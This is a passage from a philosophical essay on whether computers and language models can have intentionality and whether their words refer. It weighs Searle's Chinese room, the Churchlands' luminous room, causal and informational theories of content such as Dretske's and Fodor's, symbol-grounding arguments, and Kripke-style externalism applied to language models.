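Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, sharpened the difficulty in 1980. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips programmed to respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. The person would go on talking as before. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn suggested, the person would at some stage stop meaning anything by the words, and nobody would notice. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, a defence of Searle, accepts that the replacement could preserve intentionality, provided that the chips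 reproduce the causal relations between neurons. A program that merely describes what the chips do would not preserve it. Whitmer has analogue chips in mind, which work electrically much as neurons work electrochemically. Pylyshyn's chips are a harder case for him because they run programs that describe the causal relations and also reproduce those relations by sending real signals to real neurons.

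More than forty years of argument have not produced a consensus on whether the Chinese room argument is sound.

### What Searle leaves open

Searle accepted that machines could think because, like Atlan, he regarded people as machines that do. He thought an artificial machine could think too if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and that other chemical principles might also work. Martians, for example, might have intentionality even though their brains were made of different stuff. He called this an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll could perform photosynthesis.

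Biologists can answer the question about photosynthesis because, like the physicists with their superconductors, they know what to look for. Plants use the energy of light to build sugar out of carbon dioxide and water, and an experimenter can check whether another system does the same. Certain salt-loving microbes capture light with a purple protein that contains no chlorophyll. They use the energy to make ATP, which powers the cell, but not to build sugar. Biologists know exactly which steps these microbes share with plants, even if people disagree about whether to call the process photosynthesis.

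Intentionality can't be collected and measured like the sugar produced by photosynthesis. Searle also rejects the obvious alternative, testing for intelligent behaviour, because he would stop attributing intentionality even to a perfectly lifelike robot if he learned that a program explained what it did. He leaves it to experiment to determine which other materials could produce intentionality, but doesn't say what result would show that one had. He nevertheless says that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff. That is surely plausible for toilet paper, but he had no test to establish it, and silicon is a less obvious case.

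Searle also remarked that nobody expects milk from a computer simulation of lactation, the same point made with simulated digestion in the dispute Atlan described. Chalmers answers that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how its parts are organized. Milk clearly depends on more than organization, but the two sides disagree about whether thinking does.

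### "Causal powers equal to those of the brain"

Any verdict on silicon therefore depends on Searle's fourth claim, that a mechanism capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He says this follows trivially from the fact that brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. If "causal powers equal to those of the brain" means only the power to produce intentionality, the claim is trivial, because whatever can produce intentionality has that power. On any stronger reading it doesn't follow, since a process can be sufficient for a result without its particular powers being necessary. Flapping wings are sufficient for flight, for example, but a balloon flies without the powers of a bird's wings.

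Dennett made a related complaint in a commentary published with Searle's paper. He wrote that Searle treats intentionality as a wonderful substance that the brain secretes, as the pancreas secretes insulin, and never specifies the causal properties that are supposed to produce it. According to Dennett, most AI researchers would say that a brain produces control of a body. On that view, a program that controlled a body equally well would have the powers that matter. Searle denies this, but he doesn't say what other power the program would lack.

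Whitmer concedes that Searle never explicitly presents his own view, so he builds an argument that Searle could accept. He proposes that something has the brain's causal powers if its parts work in the same mechanistic way as the brain's parts, or in an analogous way. Since neurons interact through electrochemical currents, the parts of an artificial brain would have to interact electrically too. But Whitmer then decides that this is too strict, and that magnetic or optical interaction might also be enough if it had "the appropriate causal powers". The requirement then no longer excludes anything in particular. He ends by saying that the powers "may at this time be indescribable" beyond having some basis in the brain's mechanism, but he still thinks it more reasonable to accept Searle's view than to suspend judgment.

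Searle's phrase "causal powers equal to those of the brain" is vague. Some of this vagueness is harmless, since people can know that the brain produces thoughts without knowing how. But neither that knowledge nor Searle's phrase is enough to determine whether a computer could produce thoughts too. That would require a theory of intentionality, which the phrase doesn't provide.

### The luminous room

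In *Could a machine think?*, Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) attacked Searle's axiom that syntax cannot produce semantics. They agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they doubted that classical AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, would ever produce a thinking machine. But they denied that Searle could know this from his axiom. Classical AI was based on the hypothesis that a suitable arrangement of syntax, connected to the right inputs and outputs, could produce everything found in human thought, and the axiom assumes that this hypothesis is false.

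They illustrated the problem with a parallel argument against the theory, which James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1864, that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

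A critic in the 1860s could have supported the third axiom with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays pitch-black. The critic concludes that nobody could make light just by moving forces around.

Maxwell would still have been right. The man moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he moves it up and down once a second, the waves are some 300,000 kilometres long and far too weak for any eye to detect. Maxwell could truthfully have said that the room was full of very feeble light, but people would have laughed at him. The critic might also reply that speed is irrelevant, since the moving magnet already contains everything that Maxwell's theory says is essential to light. According to Churchland and Churchland, Maxwell's only good response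 would have been that the third axiom begs the question, that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and that physicists must find out whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. They recommend that defenders of classical AI say the same about the Chinese room, which may only look "semantically dark". They write that Searle's argument "freely exploits one's ignorance" of what meaning consists in.

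Searle replied in his own article in the same issue of *Scientific American*, arguing that the analogy fails because the theory of light is entirely causal. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and research could show that these include everything light does. Formal symbols, he argued, have no physical effects of their own. He had written in 1980 that when a machine runs a program, the program's formal properties can only bring about its next stage. He saw no point in waiting for physicists to discover further powers of 0 and 1, because anyone who knows the program already knows all the properties that matter.

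This is true of 0 and 1 as abstract symbols, but nobody claimed that abstract symbols think. In a running computer the 0s and 1s are voltages, which have effects, and the open question is whether the pattern of those effects could be enough for understanding. Searle's reply doesn't answer that question, so the charge of begging the question stands. The two cases also differ in a way that favours Searle. Maxwell had calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves and found it close to the measured speed of light, which gave him a positive reason to think that light consists of them. Strong AI had no comparable evidence. The luminous room shows that Searle hasn't refuted the hypothesis that syntax can produce semantics, but it gives no reason to believe that hypothesis.

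The Churchlands also thought that neural networks escape the argument, because they transform patterns of activity and do not apply rules to symbols. Searle had answered an earlier suggestion of this kind by imagining a gymnasium full of people who act as the units of a network but do not understand Chinese. The Churchlands replied that no neuron understands English either, and that a fair simulation of a brain would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If somebody did assemble it, the Churchlands would expect it to think, though very slowly.

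Searle's argument applies to language models as much as it applied to Schank's program, and the systems reply is an equally good answer in both cases. A language model runs on digital computers, and the man in the room could carry out its arithmetic by rule without knowing what any of the numbers had to do with Chinese. On the Churchlands' view, language models are outside Searle's target because they are neural networks, but this seems too quick.

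### Keshet's neutrality

Keshet relies on Searle's argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, his 2026 paper on language models. The paper is mainly about moral responsibility. Keshet argues that to be responsible for an action, one must be able to commit oneself to it, which requires both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard the action as one's own. Language models, he says, have neither. He intends this to hold whatever the basis of intentionality is, and he allows that the basis may be physical.

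We can conclude that a machine lacks intentionality without knowing how minds produce it, if we can show that the machine fails a necessary condition for it. Keshet's conclusion is therefore defensible if one of his grounds supplies such a condition and he can support it without taking a position on how minds produce intentionality.

Keshet's appeal to Searle doesn't supply one. Language models process symbols by learned statistical rules, and Keshet finds no evidence that understanding accompanies the process. But Searle argued that such processing is not sufficient for understanding, which leaves open whether a given system understands for some other reason. What counts as evidence of understanding also depends on what understanding is, which Keshet wanted to leave aside.

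Keshet does state a requirement when he discusses Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", the problem of how symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter. He argues that a system that learns only from text never gets beyond relations between symbols, and that its symbols cannot acquire meanings of their own without sensory or other experience of the world. This would rule out intentionality in a model trained only on text. But it is a substantial claim about where intentionality comes from, and Searle would have rejected it. Searle denied that a camera would help the robot. He also held, as Whitmer explains, that what the brain does is enough for intentional states whatever happens outside it, so even an isolated brain in a vat could have thoughts about trees. Keshet cannot accept both Searle's account and the grounding requirement as they stand, and choosing between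 them would mean giving up his neutrality.

Many current models also process images and sound. Keshet replies that their grounding is limited, because they often neglect the image and describe things that aren't in it. That is a reason to distrust their descriptions, but it doesn't show that a model has no grounding when it does use the image.

Keshet also argues, much as *Are language models rational?* does, that training rewards a model for matching the statistics of language and not for truth. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, not truth as such, and it still produced animals that think about things. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that sampling plays no part in it, which is true of the initial training on text but not of reinforcement learning, where a model samples its own answers and may be rewarded for correct ones.

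Keshet's neutrality about the basis of intentionality causes most trouble when he discusses functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. He replies that even if a language model has a complex functional structure, matching human inputs and outputs does not make its states meaningful for it. Most functionalists would agree that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, because they care about the causal roles of the states in between. If functionalism is true and a model's internal states have the right roles, the model has intentionality. Keshet can deny that it does only if functionalism is false or the model's internal states lack those roles. He does not argue for the first, which would mean taking a position on the basis of intentionality, or give the evidence about internal states that the second would require.

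His conclusion about responsibility is less open to objection, because it would follow from the lack of self-attributed action alone. He remarks that a model may output the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers can test a particular system for this behavior without first deciding whether its sentences about promises mean anything to it.

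## Causal connection and information as the source of aboutness

Keshet's grounding requirement rests on the idea that a symbol gets its meaning from contact with what it stands for. Causal theories of content are attempts to explain what kind of contact that is. Dennis Stampe started the recent discussion in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates his idea with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't explain this, because the photograph resembles Trudy just as much.

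According to the simplest theory of this kind, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. If horses reliably cause a certain pattern of activity in a farmer's brain when he sees them, that pattern is about horses. The theory doesn't require a brain, so a machine's states could be about horses in the same way.

### Dretske's condition

Dretske made the idea exact by borrowing from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

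P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Background knowledge matters because it can turn one piece of information into another. If a chess player learns that a knight is not on one square, and knows that her opponent's own pieces block all the others but one, she has the information that it is on that one.

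For Dretske, a signal carries the information that A only if the probability of A given the signal is 1. Even 0.99 is too low, because he wants information to survive copying. Under his xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A. If the threshold were 0.9, two links with probabilities of 0.91 would each pass, but together they might give only about 0.83, which is below the threshold. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if both happen to be at 72°F.

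Critics objected that hardly anything is certain, since the spring in any gauge might break. Dretske answers that we always take some conditions as fixed when we talk about information, and he admits that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. He finds "the traces of mentality" even in voltmeters, thermometers and radios, because they carry information.

Information, as Dretske defines it, cannot be false, so it doesn't account for the possibility of error. A fuel gauge stuck at "half full" in a car with an empty tank carries no information about petrol, rather than false information.

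### The cow at dusk

Suppose that the farmer sometimes takes a cow at dusk for a horse. Of every 100 occurrences of H, horses cause 97 and cows at dusk cause three. Given H, the probability of a horse is 0.97, so H doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. The probability of a horse or a cow at dusk is 1, so H does carry the information that there is one or the other. If H is about what it carries information about, it means "horse or cow at dusk". But then the farmer who looks at a cow at dusk and goes into state H has made no mistake.

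The simple causal theory gives the same result. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, uses a similar case to show that the theory cannot account for error, since whatever causes the state becomes part of what the state is about. Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984. The problem also arises when no one has made a mistake. Asking the farmer what jockeys ride will also cause H, but a theory should not imply that H means "horse or question about jockeys".

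One could count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. That rules out the cow but not the question, which can be asked in good light. Fodor also objected that even if H means "horse" in good light, this doesn't explain why it still means "horse" at dusk, rather than "horse or cow". Dretske's own answer was that a state is about what it acquired the function of indicating while the creature was learning, which brings in more than causes and probabilities.

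### Fodor's repair

Fodor tried to distinguish the right cause from the others by how the causal links depend on each other. Cows at dusk cause H only because they look like horses and horses cause H. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too. But if the farmer learned to tell cows from horses at dusk, horses would go on causing H. On Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence, H means "horse" if three conditions hold:

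1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. Anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at any given time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did earlier, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

The theory gives the right answer about the cow and about the question, but its second condition is very demanding. A surgeon with an electrode could presumably produce H in the farmer's brain whether or not horses produced it. Engineers can do the same to a neural network by writing numbers into its internal states, so if the objection works for brains, it also works for language models.

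The theory may also be circular. H is a physical event, so it is puzzling that cows can cause it only because horses can. The natural explanation is that H already means "horse" and the farmer mistakes the cow for a horse. But Fodor can't use this explanation, because he wanted the dependence to explain why H means "horse".

Boghossian adds the case of an imaginary substance, ABC, that differs chemically from water but behaves differently only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where no one could survive to measure it. "Water" doesn't refer to ABC. Yet any change that stopped water from causing thoughts of water would also stop ABC from causing them, and vice versa, so neither causal link is more basic than the other. Fodor replies that a thing must also have actually caused some of the thoughts about it. Boghossian answers that lakes could contain traces of ABC, and that this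 requirement makes it hard to explain simple concepts of things that don't exist, like unicorns.

### The horse, its image or the retina

When the farmer sees a horse, light from it forms a pattern on his retina, which produces signals in the optic nerve. The horse and each later step in this chain cause H, so why is H about the horse and not about the pattern on the retina? This is the distance problem, and Dretske's condition makes it worse. A cow at dusk causes H by producing a horse-like image, so given H, the image is certain even when the horse isn't. Requiring more certainty therefore makes H about something closer to the brain.

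Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999 shows how a solution to one of the two problems can fail to solve the other. Rupert uses the probability of H given a horse, where Dretske uses the probability of a horse given H. If the farmer goes into H on 95 of every 100 encounters with horses but on only three of every 100 with cows, H is about horses, and the theory can count him as wrong when a cow causes it. But a horse causes H only by way of an image, so horses can't be more efficient at causing H than images of horses are. Rupert can exclude the images only because he restricts his theory to natural kinds, such as animal species and chemical substances, and images are probably not a natural kind. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call solving both problems together "the hard problem" for theories that use only causes and probabilities.

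Fodor replied that no fixed list of images lies between horses and thoughts of horses, because someone with the right background beliefs can infer a horse from a hoofprint, a smell or a neighbour's remark. If the thought did not mean "horse", it would have to mean an endless "this image or that smell or...", and he thought a simple concept could not mean that. This reply helps with images, but not with everything that accompanies a horse. Commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan points out that the relations these theories rely on connect a thought with stages in the lives of cows as much as with cows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, there is no commonly agreed way to pick out the right causes.

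### Learning from text alone

Harnad's "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990) is the classic statement of the worry about machines that have only symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in "The Vector Grounding Problem", retell his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. Harnad thought that some symbols have to be grounded directly, and he proposed connecting them to a neural network that learns to sort sensory input. Other symbols can then be grounded through descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in the ability to recognize horses and stripes, one can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

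Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the argument in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It learns the statistical patterns of the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

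The prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. Language models give sensible advice about bears, having been trained on far more text about them than two islanders would ever send. Good answers don't refute the claim about meaning, but that claim conflicts with Dretske's theory. Suppose the islanders type "I have found a coconut" only when they have found one. Then the pulses in the cable carry information about coconuts, and by the xerox principle so do the states they produce in the octopus's brain, even though it wouldn't recognize a coconut if it saw one. Either that gives its brain states some degree of aboutness, or carrying information isn't enough for aboutness. The example doesn't show which. Bender and Koller also defined meaning differently, as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

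A language model is likewise connected to horses through people. Horses caused people to write about horses, and training on that writing shaped the model's parameters. When someone types "There is a horse in the garden", a horse may have caused the message and so, indirectly, the model's internal state. But people also lie, guess and write novels. By Dretske's strict standard, the state carries the information that those words are in the prompt, but rarely that there is a horse.

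The distance problem takes a new form here, because the model's state might be about text rather than horses. If horses died out tomorrow, the word "horse" would still produce the same state, but if text didn't affect the model, horses couldn't either. By Fodor's test, then, the state seems to be about text. But Fodor could reply as he did about images. "Horse", "cheval" and "the animal a jockey rides" might all produce the state, and it is hard to say what these strings have in common except that they are about horses. If so, "text" stands for an endless list of different strings, just as "images" stood for an endless list of different images in the farmer's case.

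Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can overcome the grounding problem, particularly those that developers trained further on human ratings, because this training gives them the right causal and historical relations to the world. They claim only that such a model's states and outputs can refer to things, not that it understands anything. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the problem, rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. They diagram two routes from a question to a claim about the world. In one, a person consults texts and interprets them. In the other, a person prompts a language model and interprets the output. The diagram also has an arrow for human experience of the world, which the model's route lacks.

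The comparison is useful for asking when a model's answers are reliable, which is the paper's other aim, but it is weaker as an argument about aboutness. In the diagram, the model's route ends with a person who gives the output its meaning, which presupposes that the output has none beforehand. The complaint that a model lacks "unmediated access" to the world would also count against people, since nobody alive has met Napoleon and most of us know about him through writers.

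*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues for a third view, in which language models, if they can refer at all, do so partly through relations among their internal states and not through a direct connection to things. This view abandons the purely causal theory. Whether words can refer through a chain of earlier speakers is a separate question, because it concerns the words a model produces rather than its internal states.

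### Cameras, tools and robot bodies

A camera lets horses affect a model without a writer in between. If such contact is what matters, a model that processes images has it, and its states raise the same kind of question as the farmer's, namely whether a given state is about the horse, the image or the pixel values. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that either images or a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. They explain that models trained on captioned images learn to represent a picture and its caption similarly because the two tend to occur together. A text model learns that "horse" and "saddle" go together in the same way, so a picture might be just one more piece of data to correlate.

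This shows that adding pictures doesn't automatically give a state the right content. The camera may still make a difference on a causal theory. A photograph of a horse depends on the horse in a way that the word "horse" does not, since a novelist can write the word with no horse present.

Tools are a less obvious case, but they fit Dretske's condition better. Suppose a language model requests a reading from an outdoor thermometer and receives "14 °C". The air temperature affects the sensor, the sensor determines the digits, and the digits affect the model's internal states. Every link is about as reliable as engineers can make it, so the resulting state carries the information that it is 14 °C outside, even though the reading arrives as text.

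As a robot walks around a horse, its image of the horse changes with every step. If one internal state stays the same throughout, that state depends more steadily on the horse than on any single image, which is some reason to say it is about the horse. This isn't conclusive, because the state could instead be about the whole collection of horse images.

### Anderson's robot

According to one argument, a robot could have reliable sensors and the right internal organization and still have no thoughts of its own. In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) imagines a robot, Robby, that a man named John built to mine a medicinal chemical, C1, on a distant planet. Robby has states that play the part of beliefs and desires and carry information about C1. Anderson stipulates that Robby is not conscious.

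When the price of C1 collapses, John sends Robby to another planet. By luck, conditions there distort Robby's sensors so that he reports C1 exactly when there is a valuable solvent, C2, in the ground. John fits a three-dollar device that changes "C1" to "C2" in everything Robby says, and another that changes it back in everything Robby hears. Robby's internal sentence is still "I want to extract C1", but people hear him say that he wants to extract C2.

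What Robby wants depends on whether the two devices are parts of him or attachments. If they are parts, he correctly reports C2, but if they are attachments, he mistakes C2 for C1. Anderson calls this the composition problem and argues that causal and functional theories have no principled way to decide it. It doesn't help to say that the content shifts to C2 after long enough on the new planet, because nothing determines how long is enough.

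Anderson then imagines doing the same to his neighbour Sally, who mines C2 on an alien planet while believing she is at home growing flowers. She thinks she is growing flowers however long this goes on and whatever devices are in her head, and when she finds out, she will rightly say that he wronged her. He concludes that a system's thoughts have definite content only if the system is an object of moral concern, which he thinks probably requires consciousness.

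The verdict on Sally is surely right, and it counts against any theory on which a state is just about its current cause. But Robby, like Dennett's drinks machine in Panama, is a detector that has been moved, and it is unclear whether he now makes errors or has a new function. This is a reason to doubt that his states are definitely about C2 after the move, but not that they were about C1 before it, when he was finding C1, as John had built him to do.

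It is also doubtful that consciousness can determine what a thought is about, as Anderson needs it to. It helps with Sally because growing flowers is a very different experience from mining a solvent. But if someone had secretly replaced her flowers with an alien species that looked and smelled the same, her experience would be the same, so it couldn't determine which plants she was thinking about. Her history might determine this, but Robby also has a history.

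The composition problem still arises for current AI systems. A language model often works with a search engine, a separate program that turns images into numbers, and software that rewrites its instructions. Whether the system's states carry information about today's weather may depend on whether the thermometer's software counts as part of the system.

### What a causal theory would settle

If carrying information is enough for some degree of aboutness, a language model connected to a thermometer has it, and even a model trained only on text has states about text. But the thermometer alone would also qualify, and Dretske thought people differ from such devices in how they process and use information.

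Anyone who claims that a state in a model is about horses, and sometimes wrong about them, would need to solve the problem of error and the distance problem. Engineers could run tests on a model that nobody can run on a farmer. They could train a copy on text with every mention of horses removed, or show it thousands of images of cows at dusk. If Fodor's theory were true, such tests could provide evidence about which causal links depend on which. Boghossian doubts that anyone could be sure of the result even then, since almost anything can cause almost any belief in someone with suitable background beliefs. A more basic difficulty is that engineers would need a theory to know what to look for, and the candidate theories differ on whether a state is about the horse, the image or the word.

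A causal theory gives even less support to a "no". Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all offered sufficient conditions for aboutness, not necessary ones. They had good reason not to require a causal connection, because people think about addition, which causes nothing, and about things that don't exist. So anyone who argues that a model trained only on text can't think about horses, because no horse ever affected it in the right way, needs a stronger premise than any of these theories provides.

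## How words come to refer, and whether a language model's words do

The causal theories of Dretske and Fodor are about states inside a person or a machine. Philosophers of language have a different causal theory for words, which requires much less of the speaker. Externalists hold that what a word refers to, or stands for, depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as whom earlier speakers used it for. If they are right, people can refer to Napoleon even if they never met him and are wrong about almost everything he did. Language models have never met anyone and are sometimes badly wrong, so externalism removes two obvious reasons for denying that their words refer.

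### Names, elms and beeches

The American philosopher Saul Kripke set out the theory for names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, divide it into an event that attaches the name to something, a chain of speakers who pass the name on, and a later speaker who uses it. For example, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. In Kripke's own example, someone who hears of Richard Feynman in a marketplace can then refer to him, even if all he knows is that Feynman is a famous physicist, a description that fits many people.

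Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models Refer?*, describe a case that shows how little the speaker needs to know:

1. People call a certain Italian mathematician "Peano".
2. Others learn the name from them and go on using it for the same man.
3. Lucy, who has never heard of him, reads an article consisting of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The article is wrong, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.
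4. Lucy texts the sentence to a friend.

Lucy's message is false. If her word "Peano" stood for whoever fits her only real belief about him, it would stand for Gödel and her message would be true. Her word therefore refers to Peano because of where she got it. She doesn't have to know this either. She may think she is using the name for whoever proved the theorem, but that mistake doesn't change what it refers to.

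So a speaker can refer without knowing what makes reference work, but an observer may need to know this to tell who refers. Everybody agrees that Lucy's word refers to Peano, and philosophers use such agreement to work out how reference works. There is no similar agreement about language models, so anyone who says that their words refer has to rely on a theory of reference.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that words for kinds of thing work in a similar way. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech and have the same beliefs about both. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he has said something false, so his word "beech" still refers to beeches. Putnam explained this by saying that ordinary speakers defer to experts who can tell the trees apart. He also imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before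 anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that was the liquid people on each planet used it for.

### Whether a language model can join the chain

If ants left a trail in the sand that happened to spell out Lucy's sentence, they would have said nothing about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Lucy differs from the ants because she belongs to a community that uses the name for him, and that her knowledge of him can't be the difference because she has almost none. They agree with Bender and Koller that a word's form doesn't determine what it refers to. But a language model's training texts contain words that people have already used to refer to things, and Lucy also got "Peano" from a text.

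On this view, the question is whether a language model belongs to our speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen think it probably does, since it converses much as people do. They answer the objection that a speaker must at least be able to infer "This is a tree" from "This is an elm" by arguing that connections between words are what language models learn best.

Intentions are a harder problem. Kripke wrote that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that most people never think about reference at all, so the intention can only be very light, something like an unreflective tendency to use words as one's community does. They admit that they have no clear argument that language models can have even this,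 but they also see no clear argument that the models can't.

They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it, and one day writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would say that he has referred to Peano. The example works well against the view that a speaker needs to have perceived the world to refer to things in it. It is less helpful on the question of intentions, because Izzy is human and nobody doubts that he can have them.

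Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's causal history cannot fix its reference. That history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ here, but not why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, which was present whenever H₂O was. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve the problem, since they use the word differently for different purposes. A chemist who wants a warm bath for a reaction will accept water that would be useless in isotope-sensitive work.

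This is a good objection to the idea that causes alone give words their reference, but it is weaker against the idea that a language model can inherit a reference people have already fixed. Perhaps "water" came to stand for the liquid, and not for one of its ingredients, because of what early speakers had in mind. A model might not have to repeat whatever fixed that reference, just as Lucy didn't have to for "Peano". But Ostertag also points out that each link in Kripke's chain is a speaker's intention to keep the reference the same, which leaves Mandelkern and Linzen with the question they couldn't answer.

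### Externalism without human peculiarities

Cappelen and Dever accept that the systems they discuss have no such intentions, but they think the fault lies in the theory. Philosophers worked out externalism by studying humans, they argue, so some of its details may apply only to humans. Their example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which classifies a woman as a high risk for a mortgage. SmartCredit never named anything and doesn't intend to use "high risk" as its programmers do. But the programmers trained it on cases they had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring rule penalized it when its answers didn't match the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training fixes what SmartCredit's "high risk" refers to, as a naming ceremony fixes what a name refers to when people use it.

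The difficulty is deciding how much to strip away. They concede that a theory requiring only some relation to the environment would be empty. Their rule is to choose the theory of reference that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. Suppose that SmartCredit often misjudges people who speculate in bitcoin. Its verdict might mean "high risk" on one version of the theory and "bitcoin speculator or high risk" on another. Which version gives users more knowledge depends partly on how common speculators are and on whether the bank refuses to lend to them anyway.

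The bank's lending policy could therefore affect what the verdict means. That is acceptable for a tool, and the states of Dennett's drinks machine likewise changed meaning when its new owners put it to work in Panama. But if the content depends on what is useful for people to know, it is derived from them. Cappelen and Dever may have explained how SmartCredit's verdicts come to be about credit risk, but this wouldn't give the program original intentionality.

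### The intentions that meaning may need

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that both kinds of externalism need intentions, which in their view language models lack. One of the cases they add to the bat in the window is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The natural reading is that Maya was wearing the glasses, but if Sita is short-sighted and needs her red glasses to see that far, "she" could easily be Sita. They claim that only the speaker's intention can settle which woman "she" refers to, so nothing settles it when a language model prints these sentences.

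Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment, even though the context seems to leave no doubt. In their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer and choose the meaning that makes it relevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning and think it explains how people can learn things from meaningless text.

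This is hard to accept, and their examples don't establish it. The case of the bat in the window shows that a speaker's intention can override the context when the two conflict, but it leaves open whether context settles anything when there is no intention. They also argue that an intention must determine which conventions apply to a word, since "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. Externalists can answer that the word's history determines which conventions apply.

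Hattiangadi and Schoubye use Kripke's aardvark example to argue, against Mandelkern and Linzen, that getting a word from a community isn't enough to inherit its reference, because that also takes an intention to defer. In arguing against Cappelen and Dever, they also discuss the proposal that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that a system received about it in training. They object that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a language model encodes the name in one vector, or list of numbers. So either the name has no main source, or it always refers to a famous boxer, even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

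This is true only of the list the network starts with. At later layers, the list for "Muhammad" also depends on the text before it, so a model can be in different states when it writes about the boxer and about a bank customer. Their claim that a model encodes "bat" identically whichever kind of bat is meant is also true only of the starting list. Their better objection is that an effect doesn't automatically represent its cause. Causal theories have long faced this difficulty, and a de-humanized externalism doesn't remove it.

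Their claim that language models can't have the intentions that meaning needs is less secure. They don't require the speaker to reflect on anything. On their account, for Sita to intend to say that an animal is stuck in the window is for her thought that this is so to explain her words. They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack anything similar:

- Tokens often don't match meaningful units.
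- Training aims only at predicting tokens.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its input tells it which it has.

But speech also reaches the ear as a stream of sound, mostly without gaps between words, and people can still pick them out. We can't tell from these facts about a network's design which internal states it has after training. If an intention is an inner representation that explains a system's output, then whether a language model has one is partly an experimental question.

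### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue against Mandelkern and Linzen's externalism. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds and brains of language users. They object that externalists choose their examples from names and words for natural kinds. "Democracy" and "mathematics" don't trace back to a thing that somebody once named. "Here" and "us" need a speaker who is somewhere and belongs to some group, and a language model seems to be nowhere. This objection limits which words Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion covers, but "Peano" and "water" are still among them. Even "here" isn't always a problem, since in "Here is a recipe" it refers to the text that follows.

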